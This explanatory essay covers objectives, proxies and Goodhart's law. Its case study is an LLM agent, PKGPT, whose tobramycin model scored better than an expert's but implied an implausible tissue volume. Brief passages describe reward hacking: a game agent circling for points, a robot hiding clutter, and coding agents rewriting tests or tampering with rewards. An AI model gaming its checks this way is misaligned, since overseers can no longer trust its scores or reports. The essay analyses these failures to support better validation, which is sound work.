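# When automated optimisers reach the best score without clinical or domain validity

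## Objectives, proxies and domain validity

Optimisation is the search for the settings that give the best value of a chosen number, called the *objective*. Hospitals use it to plan radiotherapy, pharmacologists to fit models of how a drug moves through the body, and AI companies to train language models. The program that adjusts the settings to lower or raise the objective is the *optimiser*. It may be a classical numerical routine, a neural network that learns by trial and error, or an *LLM agent*, a large language model that repeatedly proposes a step, runs tools, reads the outcome and tries again. An optimiser can reach an excellent value of its objective with a result that a specialist in the field would reject.

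A pharmacologist might have a few blood samples from each of thirty patients and a model with two unknown parameters, how fast the body clears the drug and how large a volume the drug spreads into. For any pair of values, the model predicts the concentrations in the blood, and the objective is the total mismatch between predictions and measurements. If each pair is a point on a map and the mismatch is the height of the ground there, the optimiser moves downhill. A *minimum* is a point from which no small step leads lower. The lowest point on the whole map is the global minimum, and the other minima are local.

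Some maps have a long valley with a nearly flat floor, where very different pairs of values fit the samples about equally well. The data are then not enough to determine the parameters, a problem statisticians call poor *identifiability*. The optimiser still returns one point on the valley floor, but which point it returns may depend on chance errors in the samples.

### Why people optimise proxies

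A *proxy* is an objective used in place of something harder to measure. For example, the mismatch between a model's predictions and blood samples is easy to compute. It is much harder to find out whether the model will help a doctor choose a safe dose, so the mismatch serves as a proxy. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives everyday examples: test scores for education, step count for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research.

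People usually choose proxies because of practical limits. A journal would like to know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that this information does not yet exist when the journal has to decide. Funds can also be short, and a standardised test has room for only some of the possible questions. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says people use proxies because true human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe.

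Neth distinguishes several ways a proxy can differ from the goal. It may cover only some of the features that matter, as step count does when used as a proxy for health, because it leaves out sleep. It may cover all of them but weight them wrongly, or it may measure something else that correlates with the goal. These differences need not cause harm. Wang and colleagues write *r\** for the true worth of a result and *r̃* for the proxy, and call the proxy misspecified when it does not preserve *r\**'s ranking of the results. For example, a thermometer that reads two degrees high in every room still ranks the rooms correctly by temperature.

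OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a proxy that ranked behaviours in the wrong order. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, to train an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire and hit other boats, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the course. OpenAI also said that optimising imperfect but easily measured proxies often works well.

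### What the number leaves out

A shopper who asks a program for the cheapest week of food that supplies 14,000 kilocalories will, at ordinary supermarket prices, get something like flour, sugar and cooking oil. The list meets the request, but a dietitian would immediately reject it because people who live on such food get scurvy. The program didn't account for vitamin C because neither the price nor the calorie count measures it.

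*Domain validity* is the agreement of a result with the field's knowledge and needs, such as physiology, physical law or the benefit of a patient. In medicine it is called clinical validity. The price of the shopping list does not measure domain validity. Wang and colleagues describe scoring as lossy compression: it reduces many features to one number, so very different behaviours can receive the same score, and a weak grader may rate a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally.

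The shopper can add some of the missing knowledge to the search as a *domain bound*, a limit or rule that comes from specialists. A bound can be a hard constraint, which forbids any list with too little vitamin C, or a penalty, which makes such a list count as more expensive. Either way, it covers only what somebody thought to write down, so a list with enough vitamin C may still lack iodine.

Domain validity also differs from a specialist's first impression. In the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, the program played Move 37, placing a stone on a line where convention forbade it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the recollection of David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, that Go players were so shocked they suspected an operator's error. The move helped win the game and is now part of Go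 knowledge. The program was scored on winning, which was also what the players cared about, so the end of the game settled the argument. Most fields lack this advantage, and a doctor who doubts a surprising dose model may have to wait years for evidence as clear.

### Four faults that look alike

A specialist who rejects an optimiser's result may see that it is wrong but not why. The cause may be a search stuck at a poor minimum, overfitting, an omission in the objective, or interference with the scoring.

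A search can get stuck on a poor solution when no small change improves the score. For example, a driver who wants the quickest way to work changes one turning at a time and keeps each change that saves a minute. After a month no single change helps any more, but the driver has never tried the ring road, which would have been faster. Both the route and its score are therefore poor, since the score is travel time. Searching for longer, or starting again from a different route, can fix this.

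Overfitting occurs when an optimiser fits the accidents of the particular data used to compute its score, so the score improves while performance on new data gets worse. The standard check is *held-out data*, which the modeller keeps away from both fitting and selection and uses only to judge the final result. Selection is included because someone who tries fifty models and keeps the one that does best on the test set has, in a small way, fitted the test set.

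Some objectives omit part of what the user wants. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose reward depends on minimising visible clutter, and which may hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. The reward accurately measures visible clutter but does not measure whether the owner can find things. The boat in the lagoon and the flour-and-sugar diet are further examples of such objectives.

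Interfering with the scoring makes the score itself false. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) mention a teacher who changes the grades. This teaches the pupils nothing, and the grade book no longer records what they know. Wang and colleagues list counterparts for coding agents, including rewriting the tests that are supposed to judge the code.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on an objective by a route that its designers did not intend and would reject. The term covers both omission and interference, so it is a poor category for counting failures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, distinguishes exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment in which the code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It advises against pooling them into one rate. Dharna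 and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that satisfy the letter of a badly written reward from agents that break the intended limits of their training environment.

In overfitting, omission and interference, the score can improve while the result gets worse. This cannot happen in a stuck search, where the problem is that the score is not good enough. Which check will help depends on the type of failure. Testing on held-out data exposes overfitting but does little to reveal an omission, because the analyst computes the same incomplete score on the new data. Finding an omission requires something from outside the objective, such as a domain bound, *human review* or *external validation*. In human review, a specialist inspects the result before use and can reject or correct it. External validation tests the finished result on data or conditions independent of those used to build it, and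 can reveal an omission only if the test measures what the objective left out.

How hard a search optimises, usually called *optimisation pressure*, also matters. It can be expressed as the number of candidates the search tries or the distance it moves from its starting point. A shopper who picks the cheapest of ten ordinary shopping lists will probably still eat some vegetables, but a program that picks the cheapest of ten million will leave them all out. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier work on reward hacking in two statements: the gap between proxy and goal widens with pressure, and the gap is a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent.

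### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began targeting the money supply to control inflation, and each chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, recounts in *Goodhart's law* (reposted online in 2018) that by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted. He concluded that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control.

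Goodhart made the remark at a conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia dates the meeting to July 1975 and the proceedings containing the paper, *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, to 1976. Goodhart meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. *Lifetime achievement*, Central Banking's profile of Goodhart, traces the more common wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her article *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) dealt with audit in British universities. The popular version is stronger than the original, in which Goodhart claimed only a tendency.

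Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, brought about by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four variants:

- *Regressional*: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it. The pupil with the top mark in a class is probably good, and probably also had a lucky day.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its highest readings understate the danger.
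- *Causal*: acting on the system changes the causes that tied the proxy to the goal. Someone picks a site for its strong wind and fills it with windmills, which slow the wind down.
- *Adversarial*: another party with different goals exploits the choice of proxy. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

The regressional variant is mild but unavoidable whenever the proxy is inexact. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, *M* = *G* + *ε*. If *G* and *ε* are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and the noise averages zero, a candidate who scores 20 points above the mean is on average only 10 points better than the mean. The top scorer is still the best choice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the same equation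 and calls this a weak Goodhart's law. In the strong form, which can arise when extreme errors are common enough, a higher measure goes with a *lower* goal among the top scores. The paper also treats overfitting as an instance of the law. A stuck search is not an instance, because the measure has not diverged from the goal.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example of the causal variant in language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but a scoring model that has learned this correlation will also reward padding. The paper uses "adversarial" only for a model that actively manipulates its proxy, and describes the models in its experiments as too weak to do so. By 2026, Wang and colleagues could list test rewriting and reward tampering as typical patterns of reward hacking in coding and tool-using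 agents.

Manheim and Garrabrant class a teacher's false grades as a causal case if the teacher set the measure, and as a different case if the teacher is an agent working to someone else's measure. An automated optimiser fits this scheme awkwardly because it can have the same effects as an adversary without having any goal beyond the measure it was given.

### What "general hazard" could mean

The clinical wording comes from Kwack, Kong and colleagues (2026), who built an LLM agent for drug modelling and warned in *PKGPT* that such agents may "converge on mathematical minima that lack clinical validity". Calling this a general hazard of optimising an objective could mean that it always happens, that it happens unless someone prevents it, or that it happens under conditions we can specify.

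Strathern's sentence can be read as a claim that optimising a proxy always fails, but whether that is true depends on what counts as failure. If failure means only that the score overstates the quality of the result, the regressional variant makes the claim nearly true for every inexact proxy. If it means that the result gets worse, one case where a hard search on an inexact proxy produced a sound outcome is enough to refute the claim. AlphaGo is an imperfect counterexample because its objective was hardly a proxy.

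The claim that proxies fail "by default" is closer to the position of John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, whose subtitle calls proxy failure an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems. That claim would be supported if failures occurred in ordinary set-ups where nobody took precautions, and were less common where somebody did.

Neth takes the conditional view, asking when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, and constructs cases in which the proxy and the true value reach their maximum together. This view is the most demanding to hold because its proponents must state the conditions before seeing the result, or the claim becomes a tautology.

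## A drug-modelling agent and the tobramycin data

Kwack and colleagues' warning about mathematical minima refers mainly to one estimate. Their agent, PKGPT, modelled how the antibiotic tobramycin spreads through the body and estimated a volume of 149 litres for the tissues outside the bloodstream. A human expert working from the same data estimated 13.2 litres, but the agent's model scored better on the numerical objective.

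Doctors give tobramycin intravenously for severe infections. An effective dose is close to a harmful one, so a model of the drug's concentrations helps them choose how much to give and how often.

### How a population model describes a drug

A pharmacokinetic model treats the body as one or more tanks, or *compartments*. The simplest model has one tank. Its size is the *volume of distribution*, V, and its *clearance*, CL, is the volume of fluid the body clears of drug each hour. If an 80 mg dose produces a concentration of 4 mg per litre, V is 20 litres. With a clearance of 3 litres per hour, the body removes 15 percent of the remaining drug per hour, and the concentration halves about every 4.6 hours.

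The concentration of many drugs in the blood falls quickly at first, then slowly. A two-compartment model reproduces this with a second tank, which represents tissues that take up the drug and later release it. The model has four parameters: the clearance CL, the central volume V1, the peripheral volume V2, and the flow Q between the tanks.

These volumes are calculated from how diluted a drug appears, so they are not anatomical. Someone who pours a known amount of dye into a bath and measures the colour can work out how much water the bath holds. If sponges in the water soak up some of the dye, the water looks paler and the calculated volume can exceed the size of the bath. Similarly, a drug that binds to tissue can have a volume of distribution larger than the patient.

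A *population* model describes a whole group of patients, giving a typical value for each parameter and an estimate of how much patients vary around it, which modellers call a random effect. It can also tie a parameter to a *covariate*, a measured characteristic such as body weight. For drugs that the kidneys remove, the usual covariate is creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter. Pooling patients lets modellers include those who gave only one or two blood samples.

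The objective is the *objective function value* (OFV). Up to a constant, it equals minus twice the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the measurements, so a lower value means a closer fit. The scale depends on the data, so OFVs for different drugs cannot be compared. When modellers add one parameter, they commonly require the OFV to fall by more than 3.84, which corresponds to the 5 percent significance level.

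### How PKGPT searches

PKGPT contains one search inside another. In the inner search, NONMEM, a standard program in the field, takes a model and finds the parameter values that give the lowest OFV. In the outer search, an LLM agent based on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash writes the models in place of a person.

The outer search has five phases. PKGPT first establishes a model that runs, then checks whether the model needs a second compartment. In the third phase it removes parts of the model if it finds signs of overfitting, in the fourth it refines the random effects, and in the fifth it tests covariates. It can't return to an earlier phase. Kwack and colleagues added this rule because, during development, the second and third phases kept triggering each other until the run had used up its budget. A run usually takes 20 to 40 minutes, compared with the days or weeks they estimate an expert would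 need.

PKGPT ranks its candidate models by a quality score from 0 to 100 rather than by the OFV alone. Convergence, or whether NONMEM finished properly, counts for 30 percent of the score. Shrinkage, a sign of how little information the samples contain about individual patients, counts for 25 percent. Stability counts for 20 percent, the precision of the estimates for 15 percent, and the match between the model's complexity and the size of the dataset for 10 percent. The search can stop once a model scores 65, if the minimisation succeeded and there is no critical sign of overfitting.

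Kwack and colleagues tried the agent on three public datasets. They ran it three times on each dataset, starting a fresh session each time, and kept the run with the best quality score. They then compared the resulting model with one that a human expert had built independently with the same software.

| | Warfarin | Theophylline | Tobramycin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 32 | 12 | 97 |
| Expert's OFV | 294.41 | 133.11 | 173.11 |
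| PKGPT's OFV, selected run | 484.43 | 166.29 | 161.73 |
| PKGPT's OFV, other runs | 1208.94 and 1620.54 | 179.79 and 898.36 | 208.39 and 177.53 |
| Clearance, expert and PKGPT | 0.135 and 0.133 L/h | 0.0404 and 0.0399 L/h/kg | 2.95 and 2.89 L/h |
| Central volume, expert and PKGPT | 7.86 and 7.22 L | 0.465 and 1.29 L/kg | 4.59 and 19.4 L |
| Peripheral volume, expert and PKGPT | none | none | 13.2 and 149 L |

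### Two datasets where the objective pointed the right way

On warfarin, a blood thinner, the expert's model had the better score and was also more defensible. It included a delay of about 50 minutes before absorption begins, and it scaled clearance and volume with body weight. PKGPT found neither feature. Its clearance and volume were still close to the expert's, but its absorption rate was about half as fast, because the slower rate compensated for the missing delay. Pharmacological knowledge lowered the OFV by 190 points, so a search that worked harder to lower the OFV would have moved towards the expert's model.

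The result was similar for theophylline, an asthma drug. The model PKGPT selected had a volume nearly three times that of the expert's model, and its OFV was 33 points worse.

The third theophylline run returned a clearance of 2.38 litres per hour per kilogram, about 60 times the value in the other two runs. Its OFV was also poor, at 898, so anyone who compared the three runs by OFV would have rejected it. This makes it a stuck search rather than a proxy failure. Kwack and colleagues trace the error to poor starting values in the first phase, which the agent could not go back and correct.

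Tobramycin is therefore the only one of the three cases in which the result that specialists rejected had the lower objective, by 11.38 points. Pressure in the outer search was low, since the language model arrived at the 149 litres in a run of only nine NONMEM fits.

### Why no guard fired

Kwack and colleagues had built in safeguards against overfitting, and one of them, based on shrinkage, acted during the tobramycin run. When a patient's samples contain little information about a parameter, the estimate for that patient shrinks towards the group average. Shrinkage ranges from 0 percent, where the estimate depends only on the patient's own samples, to 100 percent, where it equals the average. PKGPT enters its overfitting phase when shrinkage exceeds 95 percent or the OFV drops below −50.

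In the selected run, shrinkage reached 100 percent on the random effects for Q and V2, and the agent deleted both, which gave every patient the same flow and the same peripheral volume. Human modellers often do the same with sparse data. But the deletion also removed the only shrinkage figures for the tissue compartment. That left 30 percent for clearance and 70 percent for central volume, both below the trigger. Kwack and colleagues cite earlier evidence that individual estimates become unreliable as diagnostics once shrinkage reaches 20 to 30 percent. They deliberately set the trigger much higher to catch complete collapse and leave milder cases for later refinement.

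The OFV of 161.73 was also far from −50, and no other rule applied to the value of V2 itself. All five parts of the quality score are statistical. Kwack and colleagues tried other weights during development and found that heavier weights on stability or shrinkage caught some failures but worsened results on other datasets. No set of weights could have caught the 149-litre estimate, because none of the five parts compares an estimate with what is known about the drug.

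Two warnings were still visible. One was that NONMEM's *covariance step* failed for PKGPT's tobramycin model, although it succeeded for the expert's. This step measures how steeply the objective rises on each side of the minimum and uses the result to derive standard errors. It can fail when the objective is nearly flat around the minimum or a parameter is at its limit. In PKGPT's scoring, the covariance step is only part of the convergence mark, so a model can fail it and still rank first.

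The other warning sign was that the three tobramycin runs disagreed. One produced a two-compartment model, and the other two produced one-compartment models. An expert would probably have stopped to ask why, but PKGPT's procedure kept the model with the highest score.

### From 149 litres to a half-life

A volume is hard to judge by eye, but it implies how long the drug stays in the body after treatment stops, which doctors can measure. Kwack and colleagues report no half-lives for tobramycin. The half-lives and concentrations given below for the two models come from a separate calculation that puts their published estimates into the textbook formulas.

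Three rate constants describe the traffic between the tanks. The central tank loses a fraction *k*10 = CL/V1 of its drug per hour through the kidneys and a fraction *k*12 = Q/V1 to the tissues. The tissues return a fraction *k*21 = Q/V2. If *S* is the sum of the three, the slow phase has the rate

λ = ½ [ *S* − √(*S*² − 4 · *k*10 · *k*21) ]

and the terminal half-life is 0.693/λ.

In PKGPT's model, *k*10 is 0.149, *k*12 is 0.0892 and *k*21 is 0.0116 per hour, which gives a terminal rate constant λ of 0.00713 per hour and a terminal half-life of about 97 hours. In the expert's model, the same constants are 0.643, 1.49 and 0.519 per hour, and the terminal half-life is about 5.2 hours. The difference comes mostly from *k*21, because in PKGPT's model little more than 1 percent of the drug in the tissues returns each hour.

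Kwack and colleagues judged the V2 of 149 litres implausible because tobramycin spreads mainly through the fluid outside the cells, so they expected 10 to 15 litres. If tobramycin spreads only through that fluid, a half-life of four days must be an artefact.

### What long sampling found

Two older studies followed the drug for long enough to look for a second phase of decline. The more informative one, *Accumulation pharmacokinetics of tobramycin* (1978), reports on 35 patients whose blood concentrations of the drug rose slowly throughout treatment and then fell in two phases. The first phase depended on kidney function, while the second had an average half-life of 146 hours and depended on it very little.

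A slow tail in the drug's blood concentration could have several explanations, so the researchers looked for the missing drug. In five patients, they recovered all of it by collecting urine for 10 to 20 days. Four other patients died, and their tissues contained the amount the two-compartment model had predicted. Few pharmacokinetic models are checked this directly, because researchers normally treat the peripheral compartment as a mathematical convenience and don't measure the drug in it.

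*Single-dose accumulation pharmacokinetics of tobramycin and netilmicin in normal volunteers* (1987) describes 11 healthy people who received a single dose and collected urine for 30 days. Tobramycin's terminal half-life in this group was 96 hours. PKGPT's figure of 97 hours is almost the same, but the agreement is partly luck because the agent's data constrain the half-life only loosely.

The expert's estimates also look less secure when compared with the original analysis of the dataset. In *Population pharmacokinetics of tobramycin*, Aarons, Vozeh and colleagues (1989) fitted data from the same 97 patients and needed two compartments to describe how the drug accumulated. They found a terminal half-life of 26.6 ± 9.4 hours, which they noted was appreciably shorter than in earlier reports. Their central volume was 0.327 litres per kilogram, or about 20 litres for a patient of 62 kg, the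 median weight in the data. PKGPT's estimate of 19.4 litres is very close to that, while the expert's estimate of 4.59 litres is less than a quarter of it.

Kwack and colleagues also criticise the agent's central volume, saying that it should be about 15 litres in a typical adult of that weight. The expert's value is further from 15 litres than the agent's, yet they describe all the expert's estimates as plausible. The best defence of the expert's model is that its two volumes add up to 17.8 litres, a normal total for this drug, although the model divides that total in an unusual way.

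The agent's total volume of distribution is harder to defend. *Population pharmacokinetic analysis of tobramycin in serum and ELF* (Van Wart, Trang and colleagues, 2025) cites published totals of 0.28 to 0.45 litres per kilogram. PKGPT's 168 litres works out at 2.7 litres per kilogram, six times the highest of these. Studies that stop sampling early tend to miss tissue that takes up and releases the drug slowly, which may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

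The amount of drug passed in urine gives another check on the agent's model. According to Pfizer's *Clinical pharmacology*, a page of prescribing information, patients with normal kidneys pass up to 93 percent of a dose in their urine within 24 hours. In the agent's model, the typical patient passes about 66 percent in that time. The patients in the data had weakened kidneys, but raising the model's clearance to a healthy 6 litres per hour only brings the figure to 81 percent. The conflict is mild, because 93 percent is the top of a range, but it suggests that the model moves drug into the tissues too fast.

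The slow tissue compartment is therefore probably real, but PKGPT probably overstated its size. The word "implausible" fits the estimated size much better than the four-day half-life.

### What the samples could settle

Lixoft, the company behind the modelling software Monolix, distributes the tobramycin data. The dataset contains 322 measurements from the 97 patients, with one to nine per patient. Doctors took most of the measurements 2 to 6 hours after a dose. Treatment lasted 1 to 21 days, and about six days for most patients.

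In Lixoft's own analysis, *Tobramycin case study*, adding a second compartment clearly improved the fit. It lowered the AIC, a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, by 32 points, and the one-compartment model underpredicted low concentrations. The measurements therefore contain some trace of a slow phase, but they don't determine how long it lasts. For one 78 kg patient with severely impaired kidneys, Lixoft lists a central volume of 23.8 litres and three rate constants, which imply a peripheral volume of about 7 litres and a terminal half-life of about 11 hours. One of the constants, *k*21, ended at its starting value of 0.1, although the fit reached the same minimum from five random starting points.

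Four analyses of the same patients have produced terminal half-lives of roughly 5, 11, 27 and 97 hours. Lixoft's figure is for a single patient and the others are for typical patients, but kidney function alone can't explain a spread that wide.

The predictions of the two competing models show how this can happen. Suppose that a typical patient receives 80 mg by rapid injection every 8 hours for six days, 18 doses in all. The concentrations after the last dose, in mg per litre, would be:

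| Hours after the last dose | PKGPT's model | Expert's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 48 | 0.65 | 0.008 |

The models' predictions differ by at most 12 percent in the hours when doctors usually took blood. Aarons and colleagues put the unexplained scatter within a patient at 21 percent of the concentration, so a measurement from those hours is barely enough to distinguish the models. Six hours after the first dose the gap is wider, at about 20 percent, but still within the scatter. Two days after treatment ends, the predictions differ by a factor of more than 80. One late blood sample from each of a few patients would have helped more in choosing between the models than any refinement of the search.

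The expert's model also has an identifiability problem. Its fast phase has a half-life of about 17 minutes, so it is more than 99 percent complete two hours after an injection, and few of the 322 samples can have been taken during it. NONMEM's covariance step succeeded for this model, which shows that the OFV rises around the expert's solution. This doesn't rule out a distant solution with a similar or lower OFV, and PKGPT found one.

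Kwack and colleagues call the 149-litre estimate both implausible and unidentifiable. A specialist can judge whether it is implausible by comparing it with known physiology. Unidentifiable means that the data cannot determine the value, which would be true even if 149 litres happened to be right. This second claim is better supported. A fair report of the agent's fit would have been that the patients seem to have a slow tissue compartment of unknown size.

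Other modellers of this drug have faced the same difficulty and openly reported how they handled it. Van Wart and colleagues had 16 patients with blood samples over 8 hours. They doubted that the data could identify both volumes, so they forced the two to be equal, at 10.4 litres each. In *Personalized tobramycin dosing in children with cystic fibrosis*, a two-compartment model made the OFV swing by 201 points, and the researchers used one compartment instead. PKGPT's winning margin of 11 points looks rather small by comparison, although the datasets differ. *Tobramycin Clearance Is Best Described by Renal Function Estimates*, a study with dense sampling, estimated a peripheral volume of only about 4.4 litres.

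### Which error would reach a patient

The 149 litres would matter little in a treatment of ordinary length. In the example above, both models put the concentration just before the next dose at about 1.5 mg per litre, below the 2 mg per litre that Lixoft uses as the limit for toxicity. Their predictions differ only in long treatments. After three weeks, the concentration reaches the limit, at about 2.0, in the agent's model but stays at 1.5 in the expert's. The 1987 study of volunteers links kidney damage to the amount of drug that the tissues take up, so a model without the slow compartment may be the more misleading one for a long course.

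The missing covariates matter more, because PKGPT's final model leaves out creatinine clearance and so assigns the same typical clearance to a patient with failing kidneys as to one with healthy kidneys. Lixoft found that typical clearance more than doubles, from 2.6 to 5.7 litres per hour, as creatinine clearance rises from 40 to 100 mL per minute. For the 78 kg patient with poor kidneys, Lixoft used simulations to adjust the traditional dose of 1 mg per kilogram every 8 hours to 1.55 mg per kilogram every 26 hours, which is less than half as much drug per day.

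Kwack and colleagues attribute this omission to the agent's reliance on statistics. PKGPT tested creatinine clearance and weight, but neither lowered the OFV by the required 3.84 points. They conclude that covariate screening needs pharmacological knowledge. Lixoft's analysis makes that explanation doubtful, at least for tobramycin. Its statistical tests found the effect of creatinine clearance in the same data with a *p*-value below 10⁻¹⁰, and three automated searches selected it. Since the objective strongly rewards including creatinine clearance, the problem more likely lay in PKGPT's search, perhaps in the model to which it added the covariate, though Kwack and colleagues don't identify the cause.

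The human benchmark also looks weak on this point. In the expert's model, tobramycin clearance rises with creatinine clearance to the power 0.236, so an increase in creatinine clearance from 40 to 100 mL per minute raises tobramycin clearance by only 24 percent. Aarons and colleagues, like Lixoft, found a far steeper relation, and the Aarons model also predicted concentrations well in 34 further patients. Kwack and colleagues report no comparable test for either of their models, so it is unknown whether the agent's 11-point advantage would hold in new patients.

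### The proposed remedies

Kwack and colleagues propose several ways to bring pharmacology into the search. The score could include a plausibility check that flags, for example, any peripheral volume above 30 litres for aminoglycosides, the family of antibiotics that includes tobramycin. NONMEM could enforce hard limits on its parameters, or the modeller could supply *priors*, which penalise an estimate more the further it is from published values. They tested none of these on PKGPT, although other groups have tested plausibility penalties in their own automated searches.

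The 30-litre limit would have rejected the agent's V2 of 149 litres, but it could still have allowed the slow phase. With PKGPT's clearance and central volume, a model with a V2 of 30 litres can have a half-life of 97 hours if Q falls to about 0.23 litres per hour. However, at a given blood concentration, the tissues in that model would hold only a fifth as much drug as in the agent's model. If patients' tissues hold more than that, the limit excludes a real effect.

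A hard limit can also hide the implausible estimate that revealed the problem. When a wide range of volumes fits the data almost equally well, an optimiser that reaches the limit may stop there and return 30 litres, or 29. A reviewer would find that number unremarkable, although the samples support it no better than they support 149. Priors have a related weakness, because somebody has to choose the studies they are based on. Values from studies with a few hours of sampling would pull the estimate towards a small compartment, and values from the 1978 patients would pull it towards a larger one.

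Kwack and colleagues also propose sending a model to an expert automatically if its covariance step fails, a parameter falls outside its plausible range, runs disagree on structure, or a covariate from a mandatory checklist is missing. The tobramycin model meets all four conditions. The theophylline model would be sent because its covariance step failed, and the warfarin model would be sent if the checklist included body weight. An expert would then review every model that PKGPT selected in the study. Kwack and colleagues wrote the conditions after seeing these failures, so catching them is only weak evidence of how well the conditions would work on another drug.

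## Automated clinical model fitting with plausibility rules

In *A machine learning approach to population pharmacokinetic modelling automation* (2025), Richardson, Irurzun Arana and colleagues at the drug company AstraZeneca ran the same automated search with and without a plausibility penalty on data for five drugs.

### A penalty for implausible estimates

Richardson and colleagues' search covered 12,672 population models for drugs swallowed or injected under the skin. Each model combined 17 features, such as the number of compartments, the way the drug enters the blood, and which parameters vary between patients. They used a modified version of pyDarwin, open-source software that uses machine learning to choose the next model to try and NONMEM to fit it. Searches fitted an average of 140 to 326 models, depending on the drug, which is less than 3 percent of the total.

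pyDarwin ranked the models by the OFV plus two penalties, so a lower total was better. One penalty added 10 points for each estimated parameter. The other, a plausibility penalty, applied to estimates with a large standard error relative to their size and to estimates that implied enormous differences between patients. It rose gradually. For a typical value such as a volume, a relative standard error of 10 percent added almost nothing, 25 percent added about 15 points and 34 percent about 28.

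The winning models shared 15 of the 17 features, on average, with published models, as Richardson, Irurzun-Arana and colleagues had reported in *Automating Population Pharmacokinetic Model Development using Machine Learning* (2024). When they removed the plausibility penalty and kept the one for extra parameters, the winning model had abnormal estimates on all five datasets. For the asthma drug tezepelumab, the estimated differences between patients shrank towards zero and disrupted the calculation of the OFV. The results for the other four drugs were:

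| | Clearance (L/h), with and without the penalty | Central volume (L), with and without the penalty | Abnormal estimate without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribociclib (simulated data) | 23.4 and 23.4 | 244 and 166 | 564% relative error in the variability of the absorption rate |
| Camizestrant | 62.4 and 63.2 | 858 and 551 | 707% variability between patients in the duration of absorption |
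| Osimertinib | 13.8 and 13.7 | 1,101 and 542 | 536% variability in the absorption rate |
| Olaparib | 5.2 and 4.6 | 35.1 and 2.4 | 283% variability in the peripheral volume |

Clearance changed by 12 percent for olaparib and hardly at all for the others, while the central volume fell by about a third or more in every case. For tobramycin, PKGPT and the human expert likewise produced similar estimates of clearance but different estimates of volumes. Clearance determines the average concentration during long-term treatment, so even an abnormal model might predict that average correctly but get the peaks wrong.

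Richardson and colleagues also tried removing the global part of the search, which left only small steps from random starting models. The result was clearly worse for one drug, camizestrant. So on these data, the choice of objective seems to have mattered more than the thoroughness of the search.

The evidence for the penalty is partly circular. Richardson and colleagues called a model abnormal because of its standard errors or variability, the same quantities the penalty acts on. Their comparison shows that the penalty helps avoid such models, but not that the resulting models predict new patients better.

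The penalty also ignores typical values, so it would not have directly penalised a peripheral volume of 149 litres. It might have done so indirectly, since a volume that the samples do not determine well should have a large standard error. A good enough fit can still outweigh the penalty. The olaparib model with the best score implied 190 percent variability in the flow between compartments, despite an 82-point penalty for that estimate, as much as for eight extra parameters.

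### Tests against a known model and new patients

Simulation avoids the circularity because the researchers choose the true model. Huang, Standing and Kloprogge (2023), in *Development and Exploration of Exhaustive, Stepwise and Heuristic Algorithms*, compared objectives on 24 simulated datasets with well-timed blood samples. They fitted all 243 candidate models to each dataset, so a wrong choice could not be due to the search missing a better-scoring candidate.

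The model with the lowest OFV was the true one in 12 percent of the datasets (3 of 24). Selecting on OFV alone favours large models, because an extra parameter can never worsen the best achievable fit. The AIC and the BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, each identified the true model in 29 percent of the datasets. When Huang and colleagues added plausibility penalties to the AIC, it identified the true model in 71 percent (17 of 24).

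Huang and colleagues added a penalty of 10,000 points for a relative standard error above 20 percent, for shrinkage above 30 percent, and for an implausibly small amount of unexplained scatter in the measurements. Improvements in fit are rarely that large, so the penalty almost always rules out models with these problems. They had tried penalties from 10 to 10,000 points on the simulated data, so the 71 percent may slightly overstate how well the chosen size works.

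These rules contain very little pharmacology. Most of them check whether the data can support the model (identifiability), yet they more than doubled the recovery rate. They would also have given PKGPT's tobramycin model the 10,000-point penalty, because its shrinkage on the central volume was 70 percent. PKGPT did not flag the model because its own trigger is 95 percent.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Fitness functions for automated population pharmacokinetic modelling*, Huang, Fidler and colleagues tested each penalty alone, all of them together, and none, on simulated intravenous and oral data. They also varied the cut-offs for the unexplained scatter and for correlations between parameters. Across these settings, the search recovered the correct structure in 85 to 90 percent of cases, the correct pattern of differences between patients in 76 to 81 percent, and the correct type of scatter in 77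 to 79 percent. Recovery stayed within these ranges even when a setting switched a rule off, for example by setting the minimum scatter to zero, so those particular rules seem to contribute little.

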